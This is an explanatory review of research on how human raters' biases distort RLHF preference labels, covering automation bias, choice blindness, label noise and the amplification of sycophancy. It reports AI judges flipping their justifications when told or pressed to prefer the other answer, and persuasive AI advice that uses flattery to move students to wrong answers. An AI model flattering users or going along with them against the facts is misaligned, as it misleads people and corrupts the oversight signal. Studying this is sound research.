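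None of these experiments used preference labels. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked for human-like tone in five sets of them, as part of an analysis of more than 400,000 texts. To measure it, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text was more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

T = log [P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text)]

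A positive score means the text sounds more like a person. For example, "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. Four people labeled samples of text, and the scores broadly matched their judgments.

The researchers found that the preferred answers had a less human-like tone than the rejected answers to the same prompts, which they describe as surprising. Developers often assume that users like human-like language, but this result counts against the idea that raters generally reward a chatbot for sounding like a person. It doesn't show that raters dislike "I". The pronoun was one of the features most strongly associated with a high score for human-like tone, but low-scoring texts were also longer, more analytical and contained more numbers, so raters may have preferred them because they were more informative. In a smaller study by Cheng and colleagues, people objected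 to pleasantries such as "happy to help" because they made answers wordier and less informative. They also found it misleading when a chatbot claimed to do something it can't, as in "I can imagine that feeling".

Human-like tone also overlaps with hedging. One of the researchers' examples contrasts "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" with the more human-sounding "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" Raters who reject the second answer may dislike its doubt, its chattiness or both. The findings that raters prefer less human-like text and that they mark down hedges could therefore partly reflect the same preference, especially since both analyses included Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless answers.

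Researchers could separate the effect of hedging from that of first-person language by writing four versions of each answer. Two would state the claim plainly, after "I found that" or "The system found that". The other two would begin "I'm not sure, but" or "The system is not sure, but". If raters marked down both hedges equally, they would be responding to the doubt. If they marked down only the first-person hedge, the pronoun would matter too, though perhaps only in combination with a hedge. Using both right and wrong claims would also show whether raters take the hedge as a sign of care. If they do, they should be more forgiving of a wrong answer when it is hedged.

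## Automation bias and prior beliefs about the model

People may also accept an AI's answer because of what they already believed about the AI. A rater who thinks a chatbot is nearly always right about public services may accept "There is normally a fee" as the answer to the ambulance question, even though it contains no explanation, hedge or "I".

### Deferring to a competent source

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight because one thinks the machine is competent. The term comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with equipment. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) distinguishes two errors that automation bias causes. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine failed to flag, as when a rater accepts a false answer because a fact-checking program didn't flag it. They make an error of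 commission when they follow the machine's advice despite evidence against it.

Reason attribution can lead to the same over-reliance as automation bias, but it is a response to something in the answer. A person can attribute reasons to a source they know nothing about, and can defer to a trusted source that gives no reasons. This difference affects preference labels. When both answers come from the same model, believing that the model is competent doesn't favor either one, but a "because" in one answer can make a rater prefer it. Automation bias is a bigger problem when a rater accepts or rejects a single answer, or knows which answer the model usually gives.

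Some evidence for automation bias comes from a labeling task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations that carried an AI label. People corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort, and those with a more favorable attitude toward AI also corrected fewer. The effect of effort may reflect reluctance to do more work, but the effect of attitude is what one would expect from automation bias.

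*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts do tasks from their own field, while many of the others had crowdworkers do tasks in which they had no stake. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias comes from people having no incentive to check the AI's output.

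### Separating deference from reason attribution

An experiment could separate the two by independently varying a system's stated reliability and whether its answers come with rationales. Researchers would tell half the raters that the system is right 95% of the time and the other half that it is right 55% of the time. Within each half, some raters would see only the answers, and others would see the same answers with rationales that were equally plausible for right and wrong answers.

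If people only defer to the system, acceptance should depend on its stated reliability and not on the rationale. If they only attribute reasons, a rationale should raise acceptance even when the system is described as little better than chance. A rationale might also make the system seem more competent, so the researchers should ask raters how often they think it is right. If rationales raise acceptance without raising that estimate, deference can't explain the increase.

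Nobody appears to have published exactly this experiment, but some studies cover parts of it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 61.9% when they saw only a program's prediction. Adding a statement that the program was about 87% accurate raised this to 74.6%. Highlighting the words that most influenced the prediction instead, without stating the accuracy, raised it from 61.9% to 72.5%.

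Highlighting random words also made people follow the program more often, much as a placebic explanation might. Telling people that the program was only 50% accurate had the same effect, unless the statement added that this meant being right 5 times out of 10. People may therefore respond to the mere presence of a number, which is a problem for any experiment that relies on stated reliability. Lai and Tan never combined highlighting with an accuracy figure, so their results can't show how the two effects interact.

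*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), by contrast, reports that people trusted an AI's predictions more when it displayed high confidence in them, but that explanations had no clear effect on trust. The AI was right 75% of the time.

The closest approach to the full test comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They had 420 students answer reasoning questions and then reconsider five of them with advice from an AI. Some students discussed each question with it for up to five minutes, while others saw only a message stating "the correct answer". On the first four questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong, and half the students learned the true answer after each one. On the fifth, the AI always recommended a wrong answer to a question that the student had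 answered correctly and with great confidence. These are the shares of students who switched to the wrong answer:

| Type of advice | AI right on earlier questions | AI wrong on earlier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a good record made even the AI's bare answers more persuasive. This looks like deference, since those answers came without reasons. Conversation was more persuasive than a bare answer whatever the AI's record. A good record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversation and about five for bare answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that people respond to both the source and what it tells them, and that neither effect depends much on the other.

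However, the students learned about the AI's reliability from experience rather than from a description. A conversation also allows many more ways to persuade than a rationale does. For example, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

### Overseeing a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can catch the errors of a model that knows more than they do. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, but not that it was right 75% of the time.

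Participants first estimated the probability of each option. They then questioned the model, taking a median of about seven minutes per question, and gave new estimates. Half of them started by reading two arguments from the model, one for each option.

Participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the model and 71% afterward, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every answer the model had originally given. Final accuracy was 73% among people who had read both arguments and 69% among the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

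Each participant had one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) got it right anyway. Given their overall accuracy, participants must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. The model's right answers were three times as common as its wrong ones, so compared with the model, participants lost more accuracy on the questions it got right than they gained on the ones it got wrong.

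Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192 cases, people drew out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from what the model told them.

People who read both arguments did better when the model was wrong (p < .001). They also moved less toward the model's answer overall, with the odds they gave it roughly tripling on average, compared with a fivefold increase in the other group. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on questions the model answered correctly, so the arguments may have done more than make people cautious. But this analysis was exploratory, and a planned test of whether the arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones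 found no clear effect.

### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first study had little time and couldn't look anything up. For the second, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to research 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes online per question. GPT-4 had written a long answer to each question that argued for one of two options, and 75% of these answers were right. The freelancers estimated probabilities before seeing the answer, after reading it, and after their research. Half also received research questions written by the AI, but these questions didn't improve accuracy (73% with them, 74% without).

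After their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer than they had been after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group of 39 people who could earn $15 for each right answer. Research helped somewhat, because confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, but it didn't generally expose the errors.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the AI's answer. In the ambulance example, a search would quickly confirm that ambulances carry trained staff and expensive equipment, which would make the wrong answer look better supported without showing that the patient pays.

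Alternatively, the AI may have made its mistakes on questions for which online sources are misleading, in which case an unbiased researcher could also have become more confident in the wrong option. A large group researching the same questions without seeing the AI's answers would help settle this, but only ten people did so. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the 106 people who had seen the answers, but their scores varied much more, and two of them scored higher than anyone in the larger group. This fits the idea that seeing the answers led people to make the same mistakes, but ten people are too few to establish it.

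The second study can't separate automation bias from reason attribution either, because every answer came with an argument. People may have started out trusting the model, found its argument convincing, or both. Trust can also affect whether people look for evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted an AI fact-checker more used the evidence behind its verdicts somewhat less. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

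Hiding the model's answer may not solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues point out that an overseer who can guess the answer may be biased without seeing it. For example, someone checking whether a powerful model is safe knows it will probably say it is safe, and may believe the claim because the model is often right about other things.

### A second look at more hopeful results

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people on MMLU, a set of factual exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

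Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that on MMLU, people questioned the model more when they ended up wrong, sending an average of 5.6 messages compared with 4.5 when they ended up right. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 when wrong and 3.6 when right. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy does better than the model alone only as long as people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage should shrink as models improve.

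The reanalysis doesn't prove that cross-examination failed. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. Conversation length also made no difference on QuALITY, so the proposed strategy doesn't explain why people did well there.

### Beliefs about what an agent can do

Beliefs about an agent's competence can affect preference labels even when there is no text to judge. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car will drive perfectly after training and worse if it won't. A labeler who overestimates how well the car will drive may therefore prefer behavior that it can't safely imitate.

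They prove that a labeler's misjudgments can reduce the trained agent's expected total reward, relative to the best achievable, by at most the largest misjudgment divided by one minus the discount factor. A misjudgment here is an error in the long-run value of an action, compared with the beliefs that would lead to the best trained agent. The discount factor is the weight given to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In the worst case, the loss can be up to 10 times the largest misjudgment at a discount factor of 0.9, and up to 100 times at 0.99. The proof assumes that labelers apply their beliefs without random error and that training respects every label.

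In a simulation, an agent that moved at random half the time earned an average of −7.36 points when the simulated labeler allowed for this and −8.45 when the labeler assumed perfect control. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did better when the labeler wrongly assumed perfect control.

Dandekar and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of driving videos and asked which behavior they preferred. In each pair, one video showed faster, riskier driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = .015).

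The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video. The researchers excluded 121 of 259 participants, mostly through attention and quality checks, and analyzed only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Still, the videos contained no stated rationale, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that beliefs about competence can change preferences on their own. Raters comparing text might similarly prefer a model's assertive answer if they think the model is reliable and its hedged answer if they doubt it.

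### When deference is rational

People can reasonably take a source's competence into account. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who follows either the person's judgment or the AI's, whichever has the higher expected score. By that standard, someone who is right 55% of the time should usually accept the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time, unless they can tell when it is wrong.

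How well they need to tell depends on the model's accuracy. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives this formula for the accuracy of a person and the AI together:

Accuracy = 0.75x + 0.25y

Here x is the share of right answers that the person accepts, and y is the share of wrong answers that the person overrides. Accepting every answer gives 75% accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, x was 0.82 and y was 0.38, which gives 71%. People overrode wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they overrode right ones, but they would have needed more than three times the rate to beat 75%.

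As models improve, it becomes harder for raters to correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose a model answers 900 out of 1,000 two-option questions correctly. A fairly skilled rater rejects 60% of its wrong answers but also 20% of its right ones. This corrects 60 errors and introduces 180, leaving 780 right answers. When the model is 90% accurate, overriding it increases the number of right answers only if the rater rejects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones. When the model is 95% accurate, the ratio must be above 19.

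But how well deference works depends on how accurately the rater estimates the model's reliability. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students got no feedback and the final question was one they had been unsure about. They adopted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. Most raters don't get feedback either. They may know a model's general reputation, but the model can be much less reliable on the questions they are rating.

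Researchers can't tell from the outcome alone whether someone deferred for good reason. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", which can produce identical results. The researchers recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave some false information. The people who relied on it most sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information.

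### What a deferential label leaves out

Accepting the model's answers may be the best policy for someone who needs right answers, but it is a bad way to produce training labels. Suppose a rater approves all 1,000 answers from the model that gets 900 right. The labels are 90% accurate, but a program that approved everything would produce the same ones, and they can't be used to tell which 100 answers are wrong.

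The rater who checks the answers and makes many mistakes produces labels that are only 78% accurate, but much more useful for finding errors:

| Label | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| Rejected | 180 | 60 | 25% |

A rejected answer is about five times as likely to be wrong as an approved one. If the rater's mistaken rejections are fairly random, a reward model trained on many such labels can learn what the wrong answers have in common. It can't learn this from the deferential rater's labels, however many there are.

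Deference can also distort comparisons. Suppose a model answers the ambulance question with "there is a fee" in 70% of its attempts and "it is free" in the rest. A rater who compares one of each, and knows which is more common, prefers the fee answer. Training then makes that wrong answer even more common. If the model's most common answer is right on 90% of questions, deferring to it improves the model's answers to those questions and reinforces its errors on the other 10%.

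## What raters can report about their own reasons

A preference label doesn't show whether the rater checked the facts, deferred to the model or just liked that the answer sounded reasoned. Researchers can ask raters for their reasons, as Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did by having them justify each preference in writing. But these justifications, like the rationales language models write, may not give the rater's real reasons. Raters can attribute reasons to themselves much as they do to a chatbot, by finding something that supports the choice and assuming it led to the choice.

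### Explaining a choice afterward

Psychologists have studied for decades how well people can report their own reasons, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applies their methods to preference labels. It recounts a classic experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they talked about differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

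In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people pointed out the swap only 13% of the time. In most other cases they seemed to accept the face as their choice and gave reasons for it. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) adds that people may like the rejected option more after such a swap.

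Other evidence suggests that people often do know how they choose. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, each described by nine attributes. They then estimated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these estimates and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70. Morris and colleagues also found that observers who saw all of a person's choices estimated the weights less accurately than that person did, so people seem to know more about their choices than they could infer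 from their behavior.

These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. The people choosing homes had a list of attributes to compare, while few people would think of position as a reason to prefer a pair of stockings. Raters may similarly be able to say whether they put accuracy ahead of clarity, but not whether a confident tone made an answer seem more accurate. The people choosing homes also estimated their average weights over 100 choices, which is different from explaining one choice.

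### Swapped answers in a rating task

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each rater compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless answers. After ten of the comparisons, Wu showed raters one answer on a new page, told them they had selected it as better, and asked them to justify the choice. On four of those ten pages, Wu showed the answer they had rejected. The pages didn't include the other answer or label the displayed one as A or B.

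Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The rater chose an answer explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people had come to associate it with the Devil. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and didn't explain the name. The rater praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information", citing its statement about the planet's brightness. That statement can't have been why the rater chose the first answer.

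This case is not typical, however. Wu had AI models sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results manually:

| Justification | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer the rater had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped-in answer | 21% |
| Too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the answer the rater had not chosen. More than a third described the answer the rater had chosen, even though the page displayed the other one. Those raters may have had a reason in mind and written it down without rereading the page, so their justifications could be accurate. The 91% is therefore not the share of raters who invented reasons. The vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", would have fitted either answer, so they don't show why the rater preferred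 one.

### Failing to object and failing to notice

Some raters may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. Eleven of the 50 objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterward. Those nine may have noticed at the time or worked it out only when asked. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly mentioned it, so a rater who criticized the displayed answer without mentioning a swap counted as not having noticed.

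Grassi and colleagues measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, to test whether people notice swapped choices they don't report. In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants chose between photographs and sometimes saw the rejected one presented as their choice. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect swaps but hesitate to report them. This hesitation probably explains part of the effect, but pupils may widen at an unexpected picture before the person is aware of anything wrong. Few participants had unreported swaps to analyze, so the experiments also couldn't reliably distinguish noticed swaps from unnoticed ones.

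Wu argues that the distinction makes no difference to a company that collects only labels. It does matter for choosing a remedy. If raters notice a mistake but assume they misclicked, a button for reporting errors might be enough, but it wouldn't help raters who sincerely believe the reason they have just invented. In both cases, though, the justification would mislead readers about why the rater made the original choice.

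The experiment's setting probably made swaps easy to miss or ignore. Workers paid for an online task have little reason to object to what the page shows. Professional rating platforms often keep both answers in view, which would make a swap much easier to catch. The true rate is also less certain than Wu's range of 86% to 94% suggests, because the experiment had only 50 people with four swaps each, and one person's responses are likely to be similar.

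The raters may not have had strong preferences. They agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Someone who barely prefers one short answer to another has little reason to remember which one they picked. Raters who had found a serious error in one answer might respond very differently if the next page showed that answer as their choice.

### AI judges and corrupted labels

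Wu's second experiment tested whether AI judges are better at keeping track of their choices. Fifteen language models, none of them among today's strongest, chose between answers and explained why. Wu then told each model that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 rejected an answer as "unhelpful and repetitive", then called the same answer "focused, clear, and relevant" after being told it had preferred that one.

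This test was easier than the one the human raters took, because the conversation still contained each model's original choice and explanation. When Wu had the models first answer with only a letter, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although its letter was still in the conversation. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

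Most models were much worse at resisting pressure. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median switch rate across 13 models was 91.4%. A model can therefore keep track of its choice and still write a justification for whichever answer the user prefers.

The third experiment tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's data set. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, and reversing about 33% halved the larger model's. But accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels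 reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If a developer reverses 20% of the labels at random, the share favoring A becomes:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, less than half its original size. But A is still ahead, so accuracy stays the same.

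With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's preference changed on about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell only slightly because these changes fixed nearly as many errors as they introduced. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest 30%. Wu finds this worrying because swaps should be hardest to notice when a choice is close, but the evidence for that comes from the AI judges, not the human raters.

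Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were reversed, the model's picks scored no better than random picks, as expected, because such labels contain no information about which answer is better. Wu warns that this model's own scores for its picks still rose as it chose from more answers. But that would normally happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

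Together, the experiments don't show that a large share of preference labels are wrong. Each human rater recorded a choice before the swap, so the label was still the rater's own. Choice blindness is evidence about how raters justify their choices, and the reward-model experiment shows what would happen if many labels were wrong for some other reason.

### Asking the same question twice

Developers can test whether a rater has a stable preference without asking for reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a range of responses, from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, that can look identical in a data set. Non-attitudes are answers people give without having an opinion, because someone asked. Constructed preferences carry some information, but people form them on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Genuine preferences stay fairly stable when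 the timing or wording changes. A response may also reflect a fault in the task, such as a confusing question.

The researchers propose four checks:

- Show raters the same item again later.
- Reword an item without changing its meaning.
- Reverse the order of the two answers.
- Compare a rater's judgments on different items that involve the same value.

None of these checks would catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative.

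Repeating items is cheap. If 10,000 ratings cost 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to the $5,000 total. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that adding reworded items brings the extra cost to 15–25%, and that a full study with retests and interviews adds at least 50%.

The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing data sets. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers classified the greeting as a non-attitude and the Kanye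 West answer as a constructed preference, since that answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. These counts don't show how common either is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also relied on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. A rater whose scores change from day to day might still choose the same option in a direct comparison.

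Their most striking result comes from PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. In an appendix, they describe repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt. Compared with drawing from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Comparing them with the count for a randomly chosen half would show how much of the change was due to chance.

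The bigger problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency. They took the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One prompt is a question, asked in order to avoid the risks, about which household items people use for self-injury. Another is a similar question without that purpose, and the researchers themselves expect people to rate it as more harmful. Someone who makes many such distinctions can look less consistent than someone who rates every mention of self-injury at 90.

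This could also help explain why the more consistent raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the difference as evidence that inconsistency biases judgments toward leniency, but some of the lenient raters may instead have been more discriminating. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

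### When asking for a rationale helps

Requiring a rationale can improve labels even if the rationale isn't faithful. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some gave only a judgment, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. Individual judgments matched existing expert judgments 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. Taking the majority vote of five workers raised these figures to 84% and 92%.

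This improvement did not depend on anyone reading the excerpts. Requiring them probably made workers look at the page carefully, and may have discouraged people who wanted to click through quickly. It could have worked even if workers decided first and found a supporting sentence afterward.

Having a second worker review the first one's judgment and excerpt helped further, correcting 82% of the errors and introducing no new ones. In one pilot example, a worker marked a page as definitely irrelevant to someone who wanted to adopt a dog, but copied a passage about dogs that needed a new home, so the reviewer could see that the passage contradicted the judgment.

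Free-form explanations have a weaker record. Kutlu and colleagues cite a study in which asking workers for justifications alone didn't improve accuracy. In another study, having workers justify and then reconsider their answers generally helped, but less than spending the same money on more labels. The justifications raters write for preference labels are usually closer to free-form explanations than to copied excerpts.

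How much time it takes to give reasons also depends on the task. In the web-page study, experienced workers took 29 seconds when they also selected an excerpt and 27 when they didn't. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) had 332 participants judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative, and found that marking supporting words took about 2.5 times as long as labeling alone. People can often tell that a review is negative without picking out particular words, whereas someone judging a web page has to find the relevant passage anyway.

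The participants nearly always agreed on whether a review was positive, but they agreed much less on which words showed it. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was close to 1 for the labels and around 0.3 for the words. The interface also affected what they marked. When participants could drag the cursor across a phrase, half marked all of "worst movie I have seen". When they had to click each word separately, only a sixth did. Low agreement about reasons means that a marked passage is a poor record of exactly what influenced someone. It doesn't make the label unreliable, because people can reasonably cite different evidence for the same conclusion.

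### What a justification can verify

Suppose a rater prefers the answer that calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and cites an official page to show that the other answer is wrong. A reviewer can open the page and confirm the error. This check supports the label even if the rater chose the answer for its tone and looked up the rule afterward. If the rater writes only that the answer is "clearer and better explained", the reviewer can't tell whether the explanation was informative or only sounded informative.

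A specific detail in a justification is also some evidence of attention, since a rater usually has to read an answer to describe what is in it. The "morning star" justification includes such a detail, but it wrongly praised a confused answer as accurate.

A justification can more easily show that an answer has a fault than that it has none. Kutlu and colleagues had a similar problem with relevance judgments, because a single passage can prove that a page is relevant but not that the whole page is irrelevant. Some workers who had to justify calling a page irrelevant just entered "N/A". Similarly, a rater can point to a false claim, but quoting a few true ones doesn't rule out a mistake elsewhere.

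A justification also can't rule out an influence that the rater didn't notice. A rater who was put off by a hedge may sincerely cite a real but minor error in the same answer. Researchers could test for this by adapting Morris and colleagues' method. They would vary the accuracy, length, explanations and hedges in a large set of answers, estimate from raters' choices how much each feature mattered, and compare the results with what the raters believed had mattered. If raters reported the effect of accuracy well but missed the effect of hedges, developers could rely on justifications to learn about accuracy, but would have to measure the effect of hedges by changing the text.

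## What reward models and trained models learn from biased labels

An explanation or a confident tone can influence raters' labels even if the raters cannot report that it did. The effect on the trained model depends on how many raters share the bias, which comparisons the data contain, and how hard the developer optimizes the model.

### Adding the cue to the formula

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater picks answer A depends only on the scores q_A and q_B. If q stands for real quality alone, the effect of a cue needs its own term:

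P(A preferred) = σ(q_A − q_B + γ(c_A − c_B))

Here c is 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the cue influences raters, in the same units as quality. The term is zero if both answers have the cue or neither does.

Suppose two answers to the ambulance question differ in quality by 0.5. With no cue in either, raters pick the better one about 62% of the time, since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. If the worse answer also has a persuasive rationale and γ is 1, its chance of winning becomes σ(−0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.62. Raters agree with one another as much as before, but most of them now pick the worse answer.

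This assumes that the rationale sways every rater equally. If it sways only half of them, 62% of that half and 38% of the others pick the worse answer, which averages to 50%. A cue this strong therefore has to sway more than half of the raters to reverse the result.

Developers often collect several judgments and take the majority. The table shows how often a majority picks the worse answer when the rationale sways all the raters (middle column) and when there is no cue but raters guess at random half the time (right-hand column).

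| Number of raters | Shared bias | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 44% |
| 3 | 68% | 41% |
| 9 | 78% | 35% |
| 101 | 99% | 11% |

With more raters, random guesses cancel out and the majority gets closer to the truth. This is also why Wu's randomly reversed labels reduced reward models' accuracy so little. But a bias that raters share doesn't cancel out, so adding raters makes the majority more certain of the wrong answer.

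Raters can come to share a bias even if they never talk to one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that their working conditions may affect many of them in the same way.

### Why a reward model can't separate quality from the cue

Training fits only the differences between the reward model's scores. In the example, the scores that fit the labels best put the worse answer 0.5 ahead. The labels would fit equally well if that answer were really 0.5 better with γ at 0, 0.5 worse with γ at 1, or 1.5 worse with γ at 2. Each combination predicts that the answer wins 62% of the time, so collecting more labels on the same pair can't show which is right. Adding a cue term to the reward model doesn't solve the problem either, because a change in q can always offset a change in γ.

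To separate the effects of quality and the cue, a developer needs comparisons in which the two vary independently. For example, raters could compare two copies of the same wrong answer, one with the rationale and one without. If the rationale has no value of its own and the copy that includes it wins 73% of the time, then γ is about 1, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The developer could also check independently which answers are right, then measure how often raters prefer wrong answers that have the cue. Ordinary preference data can rarely be used to separate the effects, because two answers from a language model usually differ in many ways.

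A reward model can also learn to favor a cue when the raters have no bias. Suppose raters check every answer carefully, and right answers contain explanations more often than wrong ones. A reward model can detect an explanation from the wording, but it needs knowledge of the subject to detect an error. If it lacks that knowledge, it will predict the labels better by giving explained answers higher scores. A reward model could learn to penalize hedges in the same way. So a reward model's preference for a cue doesn't prove that the raters shared it.

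### How optimization enlarges a small advantage

A trained model can express a bias nearly all the time even if that bias tips only 62% of comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain why in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes, but most of their argument applies to any feature of an answer.

RLHF usually rewards a model for high scores from a reward model while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point. Under ideal training, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β (beta) is the optimization pressure, which is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point.

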